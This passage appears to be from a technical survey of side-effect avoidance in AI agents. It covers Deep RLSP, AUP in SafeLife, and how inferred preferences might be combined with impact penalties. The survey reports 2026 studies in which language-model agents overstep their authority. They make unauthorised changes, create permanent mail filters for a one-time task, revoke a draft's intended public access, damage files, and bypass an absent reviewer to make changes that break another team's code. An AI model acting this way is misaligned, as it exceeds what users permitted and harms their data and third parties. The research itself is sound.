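Nearly all the results so far come from gridworlds, where a computer can list every state. The designers also gave RLSP the rules for how the world changes, and gave the penalties an action that clearly does nothing. A robot in a real house has none of these. In 2020 and 2021, researchers replaced some of them with neural networks trained on experience. Turner and colleagues applied AUP to a large computer game called SafeLife, and Lindner and colleagues extended RLSP to simulated robots with an algorithm called Deep RLSP.

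| What the gridworld version used | Deep RLSP | AUP in SafeLife |
|---|---|---|
| A list of all states | networks that accept any state | networks that accept any view of the game |
| Features or auxiliary rewards defined by hand or at random | features that a network learned | one auxiliary reward that a network learned |
| Known dynamics | a learned model that runs backwards, plus a simulator that runs forwards | trial and error in the game |
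| A no-op | not needed | the game has one |

### Deep RLSP: simulating backwards

RLSP sums over every past that could have led to the initial state $s_0$. Deep RLSP samples some of these pasts by starting at $s_0$ and working backwards. It uses two learned models. The inverse policy predicts which action the person has just taken, and the inverse dynamics model predicts the state she took it in. Alternating between them ten times produces a past of ten steps.

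To update the reward weights, the algorithm does the following:

1. Train a policy that acts as a person with the current weights would act.
2. Train the inverse policy on that policy's behaviour.
3. Simulate 200 pasts backwards from $s_0$ and add up their features.
4. Go to the start of each simulated past, run the policy forwards for the same number of steps, and add up those features too.
5. Change the weights in the direction of the difference.

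As a formula, the estimated gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{backward}}\left[\sum_{t=-T}^{0} f(s_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{forward}}\left[\sum_{t=-T}^{0} f(s'_t)\right]$$

Suppose the vase is intact and the current weights reward breaking it. The vase is intact in the backward simulations, but the policy breaks it in the forward simulations. The difference between the two therefore lowers the reward for a broken vase. The formula leaves out RLSP's correction for lucky results, which averages zero and takes a lot of computation.

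The features come from an autoencoder, in which one network turns each state into 30 numbers and another reconstructs the state from them. The autoencoder and the inverse dynamics model learn from recordings of the robot acting at random, which are inadequate when random actions never reach the states that matter. A pendulum, for example, falls over almost at once under random actions, so Lindner and colleagues had to add recordings of an expert balancing it. A household robot would presumably need training recordings that include broken vases.

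Deep RLSP no longer has to be given the person's starting state or the exact length of time she acted. The horizon $T$ starts at 1 and grows to 10. Longer horizons, up to 30, gave worse results, probably because errors in the backward model accumulate. The algorithm still needs a simulator to run the policy forwards. When Lindner and colleagues replaced the simulator with a learned model, the resulting policies worked in the model but failed in the actual environment.

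### What Deep RLSP learned from a few snapshots

The experiments used three simulated robots: a pendulum to be balanced, a two-legged "half-cheetah" that runs, and a one-legged hopper. A policy trained on the true reward stood in for the human. Lindner and colleagues took 1, 10 or 50 states from its behaviour and gave Deep RLSP only those. They then trained a new policy on the reward it inferred and scored that policy on the true reward.

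The table shows average scores over three runs with 10 states. The "snapshot" method, the simple one from the five gridworlds, uses the features of the observed states directly as reward weights. GAIL, a standard imitation method, also received the actions.

| Task | Trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Snapshot | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pendulum | 1,000 | 335 | 3 | 1,000 |
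| Cheetah running forwards | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 | −296 |
| Cheetah running backwards | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 | −283 |
| Hopping, with a penalty for falls | 3,363 | 2,998 | 3,103 | 784 |

Deep RLSP reached a little over half the expert's score on the two running tasks. On the pendulum, the standard error of 333 implies that one of the three runs succeeded and the other two failed almost completely.

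The snapshot method did about as well as Deep RLSP or better on running and hopping, without simulating any past. Each state includes the speed of the joints, so a snapshot of a running cheetah already shows most of what it should do. Simulating the past helped more with unusual skills. Deep RLSP learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg from a single state, though it sometimes fell over, and it needed 50 states to match a jumping skill closely. The snapshot method didn't produce behaviour resembling either skill. Lindner and colleagues judged these results by watching videos, since neither skill had a true reward.

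Training longer on the rewards inferred for these skills also made the behaviour worse. The jumping became erratic, and the balancing cheetah fell or did forward flips. More policy training inside the algorithm reduced this problem but took too much computation to test fully. The problem would matter for side effects, because a robot that adds an inferred reward to its task reward will maximise the sum as well as it can.

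None of the simulated-robot tests concerned side effects, because the robots had nothing to break and no specified reward left anything out. Deep RLSP was tested on side effects only in the five earlier gridworlds, where its features were hand-written, so it is still unknown whether the features it learns would distinguish a broken vase from an intact one.

### AUP in SafeLife

SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy the cells next to it. No cell is born or dies in the eight squares around the agent, so it can disturb a moving pattern just by approaching.

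The specified reward does not depend on green cells, but the hidden side-effect score measures how much their final arrangement differs from what it would have been without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4 to the score.

SafeLife has billions of states, and an agent would need far too much experience to learn the values of the random auxiliary rewards used in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues used an autoencoder instead:

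1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps, and the autoencoder learns to summarise each view of the game in a single number.
2. That number becomes the only auxiliary reward. The agent spends a million steps learning how much of it each action would let it earn.
3. For another 3.9 million steps, the agent learns its task under the AUP penalty while the penalty weight β rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

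Increasing β gradually lets the agent learn the task first. If β is too high too early, the agent avoids the penalty by doing nothing.

The table compares AUP with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty. The last column describes an agent with a simpler penalty, which applies to every cell that differs from its initial state.

| Task | AUP's side effects, compared with no penalty | AUP's reward, compared with no penalty | Simple penalty, compared with AUP |
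|---|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns | 28% | higher | few side effects too, less reward |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same | fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build grey patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower | fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build grey patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

The simple penalty did well on side effects in the first three tasks because those worlds stay still unless the agent acts, so any difference from the initial state is the agent's doing. In the fourth task, where yellow cells keep appearing, the agent wandered erratically. The initial-state baseline showed the same weakness with the toy train and the sushi.

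AUP earned more reward than the simple penalty partly because it penalises reversible changes less. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can get from one state to another and back in at most $k$ steps each way, the value of any auxiliary reward between 0 and 1 differs between those states by at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

With the discount factor of 0.97 used in SafeLife, a change that takes one step to undo can alter the value by at most 1, one that takes ten steps by at most about 8.7, and an irreversible one by at most about 33. The agent can therefore push a crate aside with little penalty if it can easily push it back.

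### Where AUP struggled

When β rose to 0.5 instead of 0.1, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Turner and colleagues could not explain why four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, although extra rewards had helped in the gridworlds. A random auxiliary reward computed directly from the screen, without an autoencoder, cut side effects by 48% in the task with yellow cells but did little in the others.

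Turner and colleagues trained most of the agents on eight levels and scored them on those same levels. Side effects tended to increase with more levels, though AUP still caused fewer than the agent with no penalty. The results also varied with the levels drawn. In a separate set of runs on the first task, AUP kept 98% of the reward but caused just over half the side effects, compared with 28% in the main experiment.

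SafeLife is therefore good evidence that AUP can work without a list of states, but weaker evidence that one set of design choices will work in new environments. The game also has a no-op action, and Turner and colleagues point out that some environments lack one.

### The cost of computing each method

AUP took 8 GPU-hours per run in SafeLife, compared with 6 for the same learning algorithm without a penalty. Computing relative reachability directly would take much more computation, because it requires measuring how easily the agent can get from each state to every other state. With a billion states, that is $10^{18}$ pairs.

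The computation RLSP needs also grows with the number of states. Deep RLSP avoids this but trains several networks and repeatedly retrains a policy. For the cheetah, each update of the weights included 10,000 simulator steps of policy training, and training the final policy took another 2 million. Lindner and colleagues do not report total computing hours, so the computation used by Deep RLSP and AUP can't be compared directly.

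### From game worlds to office software

In his 2022 dissertation, Turner followed the SafeLife work with a theory that models side effects as a game between a person and an AI. The AI acts before the person reveals their objective, so it does best by performing well on average across the plausible objectives. In 2026, Overman and Bayati adapted the AUP penalty to agents that include language models, and tuned β from observed losses to keep harm near a chosen rate.

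Language-model agents can read an email or a settings file without a hand-written list of features, but they still lack a reliable model of the effects of actions such as sending an email. Several studies in 2026 measured the resulting side effects.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the designers listed the changes that the user's request authorised, and a program counted any other change as a side effect. For example, an agent might reply to a customer as asked and then comment on an internal ticket. Unauthorised changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of those that achieved the user's goal.

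Much of this came from ambiguous requests, such as forwarding an email when two messages fit the description. The models were told to ask when a request was ambiguous, but 38.8% of the time they acted without asking. With those tasks excluded, 4.1% of successful runs still included an unauthorised change. The models date from early 2026, so the rates may not hold for newer ones. The rates also include all breaches of permission, regardless of how much harm they did.

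For an agent like this, asking a question replaces the no-op. In a smaller test with three models, a rule requiring confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52–71%, but it also lowered the share of goals achieved by 13–17 percentage points. The designer faces the same kind of trade-off as with β, since an agent that always asks makes no unauthorised changes.

*ClawsBench* (2026), another test of office agents, includes cases where the agent did far more than its task needed. Claude Opus 4.6 created more than 23 permanent mail filters when asked for a one-time clean-up. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked to lock down sensitive files, also removed public access from a blog draft that its owner had shared on purpose. An impact penalty might have discouraged the filters. The blog draft's existing public setting was evidence of what its owner wanted, the kind of evidence RLSP was designed to use.

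Outside simulated offices, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 207 reports of incidents and exploits in which agents harmed people's files. Overwriting and other writes made up 44%, deletions 39% and leaked secrets 17%. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Because these are reported cases, the figures don't show how often such harm happens.

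An agent can foresee some harms only by connecting two facts that are harmless on their own, such as an allergy mentioned in one place and a meal ordered in another. *SEAM* (2026) tests computer-using agents on such hazards. According to its subtitle, they "Know the Harm Between Screens, and Commit It Anyway". If so, better prediction alone won't prevent these side effects, just as it didn't stop the agent from breaking the vase.

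### Labels in place of a world model

A designer can also tell the agent directly which actions are hard to undo. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) labels each software tool by whether it only computes, reads data, makes a correctable change, or does something irreversible. Sending an email counts as irreversible, because the recipients may read it. A program can then check whether the agent asked for confirmation before every irreversible action, without predicting the action's effects.

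These labels partly replace a reachability measure, but they are much coarser. For example, deleting an empty draft gets the same label as deleting a finished thesis. Training on labelled tools also helped less with tools the models had not seen. The small models had partly learned to associate confirmation with particular tool names.

An agent that causes damage may be able to repair it. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 comparisons of repair plans and trained a model to choose the plan people would prefer. Human judges rated the resulting repairs 120 Elo points above those of an unaided agent, equivalent to winning about two comparisons in three. People generally favoured quick, narrowly targeted repairs, but agreement between individual judges was low. This is a form of offsetting in which human preferences, rather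 than a baseline, determine how much to repair.

### A penalty for harmful favours

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) contains the closest thing to an impact penalty in these tests of language-model agents. Two agents work on separate tasks in a shared code repository. One, the requester, needs a change to a file that only the other, the owner, may edit. Such changes are supposed to go through a reviewer, who is unavailable. If the owner makes the change anyway, Choudhury and colleagues call it a favour.

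Every task in the test of the penalty was set up so that the obvious change would break software belonging to a team that wasn't there. The owner could always make a safer change that also met the requester's need, such as adding a new setting for the requester instead of editing one that everybody used.

Normally, an agent earned 10 points for each test its own work passed. Under the penalty, both agents also lost 10 points for each of the absent team's tests that failed. The agents learned of this rule from their instructions, without any further training, and saw a running record of the points they had lost. Two other groups received no penalty but saw automatic reports of failed tests. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. Each row covers 200 tasks, all run with GPT-6-Luna.

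| Condition | Favours | Harmful favours | Harmless favours | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 155 (77.5%) | 68 | 87 | 43.9% |
| Penalty, with a record of points lost | 141 (70.5%) | 34 | 107 | 24.1% |
| Reports of failed tests | 165 (82.5%) | 42 | 123 | 25.5% |
| Reports that also identify the edit responsible | 174 (87.0%) | 36 | 138 | 20.7% |

Under the penalty, the agents did half as many harmful favours and more harmless ones, so they didn't simply help less. But they also learned from the record of lost points that they were causing harm. When agents received reports of the harm without a penalty, harm fell by nearly as much, and they did more favours than under the penalty. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty itself.

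This penalty also isn't neutral about values, because it depends on tests that specify what the absent team needs. The agent loses 10 points for a tiny change that breaks one test, but nothing for a huge change that breaks none. Relative reachability and AUP are meant to protect the vase without any mention of vases, whereas this rule is more like a designer remembering to write "minus 10 for each broken vase". The results show that language-model agents can respond to a stated penalty for harming others, but not whether a general measure of change would work for them.

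Choudhury and colleagues tested a stricter rule, telling agents to make only the changes their own task needed. The agents stopped doing favours altogether, even harmless ones, and the requester completed none of its tasks.

Their main experiment also suggests that agents can learn from what people reject. In one version, the reviewer was present for two warm-up tasks and rejected harmful requests. In the other, the warm-up requests were harmless. GPT-6-Luna caused harm in 25.0% of its favours on trap tasks after seeing the rejections, compared with 49.7% after the harmless warm-up. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused almost no harm in either version, so the choice of model can matter as much as the intervention.

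### Reading preferences from files and settings

A person's computer contains far more evidence of what they want than Alice's room does. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang et al., 2026) simulates a desktop with about 42,000 records belonging to one fictional user, including emails, bank payments and food orders. The best of six models, Claude Opus 4.6, fully completed 55.4% of the 184 tasks. Eleven tasks require the agent to infer a habit, such as how much the user usually tips. The user asks for this information directly, so these tasks don't test whether an agent would notice a preference that nobody mentioned.

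*FileGram* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) infers habits from how a person reads, edits and organises files. Its best system answered 59.6% of questions about simulated users correctly, while the best existing methods reached about 50%. The system learns from a record of the person's actions, much richer evidence than the single state available to RLSP. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone assistants, separates preferences that an agent can infer from a user's history from those it can learn only by asking. RLSP cannot make that distinction when it returns a single set of weights.

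*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) provides the evidence closest to the vase example. In its 365 tasks, someone wrongly blames a problem on correct work, and the agent may damage that work while trying to fix it. Agents damaged the work less often when saved evidence in the workspace supported it than when they had only just finished it. What the agent finds in the workspace therefore does help it decide what to leave alone. However, the workspace records the reasons for the existing work, while Alice's room has no record of why the vase is intact.

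None of these studies compares an agent that infers preferences from the state of the world with one given an impact penalty. The only direct comparison found so far is in Shah and colleagues' five gridworlds.

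## Ways to combine inferred preferences with an impact penalty

In those gridworlds, RLSP failed to protect the far-away vase, and relative reachability let the train run out of power. Each agent avoided the other's mistake, which suggests giving one agent both the inferred reward and the impact penalty. The inferred reward can be a separate term alongside the penalty, change what the penalty measures, or determine where it applies.

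### Three actions and one sum

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. A robot considers three actions that deviate equally from the baseline, and takes any action whose total reward is above zero. The weight λ on the specified reward is 1.

| Action | Specified reward | Inferred reward | Deviation | What Alice wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a vase she often walked around | 0.1 | −1 | 0.5 | no |
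| Breaking a vase far from her usual path | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | no |
| Putting the last battery in the train | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | yes |

With the inferred reward but no penalty, the totals are 0.1 for the far vase, −0.9 for the other vase and 0.4 for the battery, so the robot breaks the far vase. With the penalty but no inferred reward, the totals are 0.1 − 0.5β for each vase and −0.5β for the battery. Any β above 0.2 saves both vases, but any positive β also stops the robot from putting the battery in the train.

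The simplest combination adds everything up:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{inferred}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{spec}} - \beta d$$

The totals become −0.9 − 0.5β, 0.1 − 0.5β and 0.4 − 0.5β. The robot gets all three actions right if β is between 0.2 and 0.8.

This design needs a list of features, a model of Alice, a baseline and a deviation measure. The designer also has to set two weights, β and λ, that depend on each other. Saving the far vase requires a β above 0.2λ, but the battery limits β to 0.8, so no β works once λ reaches 4. The size of the inferred rewards also depends on RLSP's prior. If a narrower prior cut them to a quarter, the battery's limit would fall to 0.2 and again no β would work.

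The penalty still counts against changes that Alice evidently wants. If she valued another change at 0.05, and it had the same deviation, the robot would not make it at any β that saves the far vase.

### Merging the specified and inferred rewards

Shah and colleagues tested two ways of combining the specified and inferred rewards, neither of which included an impact penalty. One is the sum described in the second section. The other is a Bayesian method that centres RLSP's Gaussian prior on the specified weights instead of the usual zero. The robot then uses the reward that RLSP returns as its final reward.

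This looks more principled, but it assumes that Alice's own reward is probably close to the reward she specified for the robot. Shah and colleagues point out that she probably wrote the specified reward to change a state she had already arranged to her liking, so the two rewards will differ in a predictable way. Yet the prior has to favour the specified reward, or the robot would have no reason to do its task.

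In a simplified calculation, the specified reward gives the purple door a weight of 1. Alice had one chance to finish there, which was as easy as finishing anywhere else, but she finished elsewhere. With a standard deviation of 1, RLSP lowers the door's weight to about 0.4, although where Alice went is poor evidence of where she wants the robot to go. A standard deviation of 0.5 keeps the door's weight at about 0.83, but it also shrinks the weight RLSP infers for broken vases from the five crossings, from about −1.2 to −0.5.

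Shah and colleagues compared the two methods in the vase, train and battery worlds while varying the standard deviation. They left out the apple world because its specified reward is zero, which makes the methods identical. The methods performed very similarly, with some evidence that the sum was slightly less sensitive to the standard deviation. One practical advantage of the sum is that the two rewards can use different features.

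### What Alice was doing and what she wants left alone

Neither method keeps Alice's own errand out of the robot's final reward. Shah and colleagues propose splitting the inferred weights into a task part, such as "go to the black door", and a frame part, such as "don't break vases". The robot would then use

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{frame}} + \lambda\, \theta_{\text{spec}}$$

A single state gives little basis for separating Alice's goals from the frame conditions, meaning what she wants left unchanged, because her position and the intact vase are both just features of $s_0$. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling her as pursuing several subgoals, or the room as the work of several people with different goals. The frame conditions would be the preferences shared across those goals.

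Suppose the robot sees the room after each of three visits, with five crossings per visit, and Alice finishes at a different door each time. The visits don't favour any one door, but the odds that she cares about the vase rise from 29:1 to about 25,000:1. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) also concerns learning from several tasks. A common-sense reward that applied to all of them could serve as the frame.

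The split creates a new way to fail, because the designer or the method could put a preference in the wrong group. Alice may have kept the train running only for an errand, or she may always want it running. If the method treats this preference as an errand, the robot discards the 0.4 in the example and lets the train stop. RLSP would then lose its advantage over relative reachability in the battery world.

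### Treating the specified reward as evidence

A different prior would avoid reading a forgotten preference as indifference. It comes from inverse reward design, a method that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. As Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, explain, designers usually try out a reward in some training environments and revise it until the agent behaves well there. The reward they settle on, $\tilde\theta$, is therefore evidence about the true reward $\theta^*$:

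$$p(\tilde\theta \mid \theta^*) \propto \exp\left(\theta^{*T} \mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta}$ is the expected total of each feature that an agent following $\tilde\theta$ accumulates in training. A specified reward is more probable if it leads to behaviour that scores well under the true reward.

If the training rooms contained no vases, a weight of zero on broken vases had no effect there, so it is not evidence of whether the designer cares about them. The distribution for that weight stays as wide as before, while the distribution for the door's weight narrows. RLSP could use the resulting distribution over both weights as its prior. The robot would start out knowing that the door matters but unsure about vases, and would then learn about them from the room. It would remain unsure about the far vase, which a penalty or a question could still protect.

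Testing this would require new environments, because inverse reward design needs training environments separate from the place where the agent will work, and RLSP needs a place where somebody has already been acting on their preferences. Krakovna and colleagues also note that inverse reward design assumes the specified reward is correct for the training environments. If a training room contained a vase and the designer overlooked its breaking, the method would treat the breakage as evidence that she didn't mind.

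### Whether a penalty can be neutral about values

In the three-action example, every action has a deviation of 0.5, and the specified reward ranks both breakages above the battery. A penalty that depends only on the size of a change subtracts the same amount from each, so it can't reverse that order. Reversing it requires some information about what Alice wants.

In her AXRP interview, Krakovna repeated her doubt that a useful penalty can be neutral, and said preferences could enter it through the description of the world and the weights on different options. The description should be as coarse as possible while separating states that people value differently. If Alice prefers green vases to red ones, the description has to record colour but can ignore the positions of molecules. Krakovna hoped that an agent trained on household tasks would learn such features by itself, and thought the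 weights might then be unnecessary.

The battery example suggests that a good description is not always enough. Even if the description records every battery and the state of the train, relative reachability would still penalise using a battery, because the description doesn't show that Alice prefers a running train to a spare battery.

This raises Filan's objection again, that a designer who knows people's values does not need a penalty. Krakovna was not certain of the answer, but she thought a separate penalty term would make the reward more interpretable. In the example, the far vase has a specified reward of 0.1, an inferred reward of 0 and a penalty of 0.5β. A designer who sees these separately, rather than as a single total, can tell that the robot spared the vase because of the general penalty and not because of any evidence about Alice. The designer could also raise β for a room full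 of antiques without repeating the inference.

Krakovna and colleagues gave a further reason in their first paper. An agent might learn to avoid side effects from human oversight alone, but they thought its success would depend on how varied the supervised situations were. They expected a built-in penalty to be more reliable and to reduce the human input the agent would need to learn the rest.

### Putting inferred preferences inside the penalty

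Relative reachability averages over all states equally. The average could instead weight each state by its inferred reward, for example in proportion to the exponential of that reward.

In a room with one vase and an inferred reward of −1 for breaking it, states with the vase intact get 73% of the weight, so breaking the vase gives a deviation of 0.73 instead of 0.5. The deviation for breaking the far vase stays at 0.5. Using the battery makes every state with a spare battery unreachable, but those states now have 40% of the weight, so the deviation for using it falls to 0.40.

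Each of the three numbers improves or stays the same, but the robot still doesn't deliver the battery. If the inferred reward appears only in the weights, the battery's total is −0.40β, which is negative for every positive β. The design therefore helps only with changes the designer has asked for. If the specified reward gave 0.3 for the battery, the highest workable β would rise from 0.6 to about 0.75.

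The inferred preferences could replace the random auxiliary rewards in AUP. But AUP penalises gains as well as losses, so an auxiliary reward for a running train could increase the penalty for delivering the battery. To avoid this, the designer would have to penalise only losses, and would then lose AUP's protection of the off-switch.

### Applying the penalty where the inference is uncertain

RLSP gives the far vase a weight of zero because it has no evidence, not because it has evidence that Alice is indifferent. A third design multiplies the penalty by a number $u$ that expresses how uncertain the inference remains:

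$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{inferred}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{spec}} - \beta\, u\, d$$

Suppose $u$ is 0.1 for the near vase, 1 for the far vase and 0.2 for the battery.

| Action | Plain sum | With the penalty scaled by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the near vase | −0.9 − 0.5β | −0.9 − 0.05β |
| Breaking the far vase | 0.1 − 0.5β | 0.1 − 0.5β |
| Delivering the battery | 0.4 − 0.5β | 0.4 − 0.1β |
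| Values of β that get all three right | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 4 |

The top of the range is now 20 times the bottom, up from 4, so a designer who lowers β in steps is much less likely to miss the range. The near vase loses most of its penalty, but the inferred reward still protects it.

The result depends on how the designer measures uncertainty. The sampling version of RLSP returns a distribution for each weight, which can be turned into one number in several ways. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the vase weight still has a standard deviation of 0.74 after the five crossings. It is uncertain how much Alice cares about the vase, but there is only a 4% chance that she would like it broken. A measure based on the standard deviation would therefore set $u$ at 0.74, and one that doubles the chance of having the wrong sign would set it at about 0.08. If the battery also had a $u$ of 0.74,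 its limit would drop from 4 to about 1.1.

### A combination tested in a toy kitchen

Krasheninnikov and colleagues combined RLSP with an impact penalty in one experiment. Their starting problem was that two sources can disagree about what a person wants. For example, Alice says she wants avocado toast, but she almost always eats cake. Multiplying the two likelihoods, as Bayes' rule would suggest, works badly if one source rests on a wrong model, because every possible reward is then improbable under one source or the other. They wanted the agent to become less certain when the sources conflict.

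Their agent merges the two rewards into a distribution and uses it in a modified form of AUP:

$$\text{Impact}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\max\left(Q_r(s,\varnothing) - Q_r(s,a),\, 0\right)\right]$$

The average is over rewards $r$ drawn from the distribution, and gains count as zero. This gives the far vase some protection even though its average weight is zero. If the weight is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, breaking the vase lowers half the sampled rewards, and the average loss is about 0.4. If a change increases every sampled reward, the penalty is zero.

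The agent subtracts β times this impact when it chooses its next action, but leaves the penalty out of the reward it uses for planning. It can therefore begin a plan that would eventually have a large impact, and stop just before a step that would make something Alice might want impossible.

Merging by simple addition defeats the purpose, because it produces a single reward and leaves the penalty no alternatives to preserve. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared seven merging methods, including a new one called Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD). To draw one sample, MIRD does the following:

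1. It picks a random proportion, such as 30% to 70%.
2. It simulates a set of behaviours in which that share follows the first reward and the rest follow the second.
3. It uses inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward that explains the whole set.

An agent following any sampled reward provably does at least as well, by the true reward, as it would under the worse of the two original rewards. The proof assumes that the agent acts with the same degree of randomness as in the simulations.

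In the kitchen, the agent can turn flour into dough and then into cake or toast, or turn the flour directly into pasta. All of these steps are irreversible. For the test with RLSP, the kitchen already contained a cake. RLSP inferred a reward of about 0.1 for cakes and almost nothing for other food, and the experimenters wrote a second reward of 1 for cakes. Under six of the seven methods, the agent made another cake. The seventh treated the two rewards as noisy measurements of the true one, which left about a 22% chance that cakes were bad, so the agent did not make another.

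This shows that RLSP and AUP can work together when the two rewards agree. It doesn't show that combining them prevents more side effects than using either alone, because the experimenters did not compare the agent with one that used only RLSP or only AUP, and the kitchen contained nothing for it to damage by accident.

In one test, two hand-written rewards disagreed about whether to make toast or cake. The best behaviour was to make dough, which both dishes need, and then stop. Adding the rewards always led the agent to make toast, which had the higher weight. MIRD and a variant of it kept the choice open most reliably, though the agent sometimes did nothing because the inferred reward samples gave dough a negative weight.

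In another test, both rewards put a small weight on pasta and a large weight on either cake or toast. MIRD made the flour into dough, giving up pasta. The variant can take each feature's weight from either source, so it kept the flour in case both large weights were wrong. Allowing for more kinds of error in this way leaves the agent fewer safe actions.

### Considering other people's future rewards

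AUP and relative reachability protect what the agent could do later. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, look instead at what other people or agents will be able to achieve after it has finished. At its last step, the agent receives an extra

$$\gamma\, \alpha \sum_{V} P(V)\, V(s')$$

where $s'$ is the state it leaves behind, each $V$ is a value function that somebody else might have, $P(V)$ is its probability, and $\alpha$ sets how much the agent cares. In one variant, $\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$ replaces $V(s')$, so the agent loses reward for leaving others worse off than at the start but gains nothing for leaving them better off.

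One of their gridworlds has a workshop with a single key that two agents need. They tested a version in which the agents act at the same time and the extra reward depends on the other agent's rewards during the task. Returning the key reduces the first agent's reward by 1 and spares the second agent a loss of 90. The first agent kept the key when $\alpha$ was below 1/90 (about 0.011) and returned it above that. When $\alpha$ was above 1, it let the other agent go first.

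Alamdari and colleagues don't use RLSP, but it could supply the distribution over value functions that their method needs. They say they have not addressed how to obtain a realistic one, and suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing. The sampling version of RLSP produces a distribution over rewards, from which a computer could calculate value functions in a small world. With the full version of the extra reward, the robot would then have a reason to deliver the battery.

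Their approach has weaknesses that RLSP would not remove. An agent might put off finishing so that it is never penalised for the state it leaves behind. It might also harm somebody and do just enough good elsewhere to make up for it. The variant that counts only losses uses the initial state as its baseline, a choice that caused interference in the Sushi world. Different people's rewards may also be on different scales, so there is no obvious way to add them. That last problem matters more in a follow-up, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), which applies the idea to agents that serve a group, whereas RLSP assumes a single person.

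Protecting people's options may sometimes work better than guessing their goals. Alamdari and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Yuqing Du and colleagues in which an assistant tried to increase a person's control over their surroundings. In some cases, this assistant did better than ones that tried to infer the person's goal and help with it.

### When to ask Alice

Adding two rewards can hide a conflict between them that the user could quickly resolve. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give the example of an assistant booking a flight for Alice, who can pay \$1 for 9 hours, \$2 for 5 hours, \$6 for 2 hours or \$9 for 1 hour. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually chosen cheap ones. The reward based on her statement weights time nine times as heavily as cost, and the reward based on her past choices does the reverse. The first favours the 1-hour flight and the second favours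 the 9-hour flight. An equal sum of the two favours the 5-hour flight, which neither source supports. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would have the assistant ask Alice before booking.

Lindner and colleagues suggest that the agent request feedback when an action has a large impact penalty, particularly if the task reward favours that action. The penalty would trigger this request instead of reducing the agent's reward. In the example, the robot would ask about the far vase.

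*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) had already presented a method for choosing such questions. The agent may change only those features of the world that its user has explicitly permitted it to change. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch in a building with doors, boxes and a carpet. It first finds the best plan with no side effects, and can then ask whether certain side effects would be acceptable. It chooses the question by minimax regret, which means it minimises the worst possible loss from a poor choice of question. A shorter version, *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, reports that the method is faster than a more exhaustive search and finds better questions than the best known rule of thumb.

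The 2018 method assumes the robot already has a safe plan to fall back on. The follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, drops that assumption. Every route to the switch now disturbs something, so the robot must ask, for example, whether it may move a particular box. It tries to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

Inferred preferences could help such a robot decide what to ask first. Suppose it leaves all three things in the example alone unless Alice permits the change, and there is a 5% chance she would allow it to break the near vase, 50% for the far vase and 90% for the battery. Multiplying each chance by what the robot would gain gives the value of asking, which is 0.005, 0.05 and 0.36 respectively. The robot should ask about the battery first, although it is most uncertain about the far vase. If the time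 Alice would lose answering a question is worth more than 0.05, the robot should walk around the far vase without asking.

Questions also need to come at the right time. Krasheninnikov and colleagues remark that people would be unhappy with a household robot that had to learn how they want their walls painted before it would bake a cake. Asking also has a drawback, as we saw with the confirmation rule for office agents in the previous section.

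### Errors that the two terms share

A second safeguard helps most when it fails in different situations from the first. The inferred reward and the impact penalty both depend largely on people having already arranged the world to suit themselves. Where people haven't done so, the reward and the penalty can lead to the same mistake.

Suppose Alice asks the robot to throw out a pile of old newspapers after passing up five chances to do it herself. The specified reward for removing the pile is 1. By the same calculation as for the book on the floor, RLSP infers a weight of about −1.2 on removing it. Without a penalty, the robot does as she asks if λ is above 1.2. With a penalty, if removing the pile has a deviation of 0.5 and β is 0.5, λ must be above 1.45. But the robot saves the far vase at that β only if λ is below 2.5, so the designer has less room to raise λ to correct for the wrong inference.

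RLSP and the penalty can also share a faulty model of the world. If the model doesn't include the fact that vases break, RLSP learns nothing from an intact vase, and the penalty counts no loss from a collision.

Suppose each term misses 10% of harmful actions. If the misses were independent, both terms would miss only 1% of harmful actions. If half of each term's misses came from a gap in the model they share, both would miss about 5.3%, and changing β or λ would barely help. Giving each term its own model or description of the world could reduce the overlap, but developers would have to build and check both.

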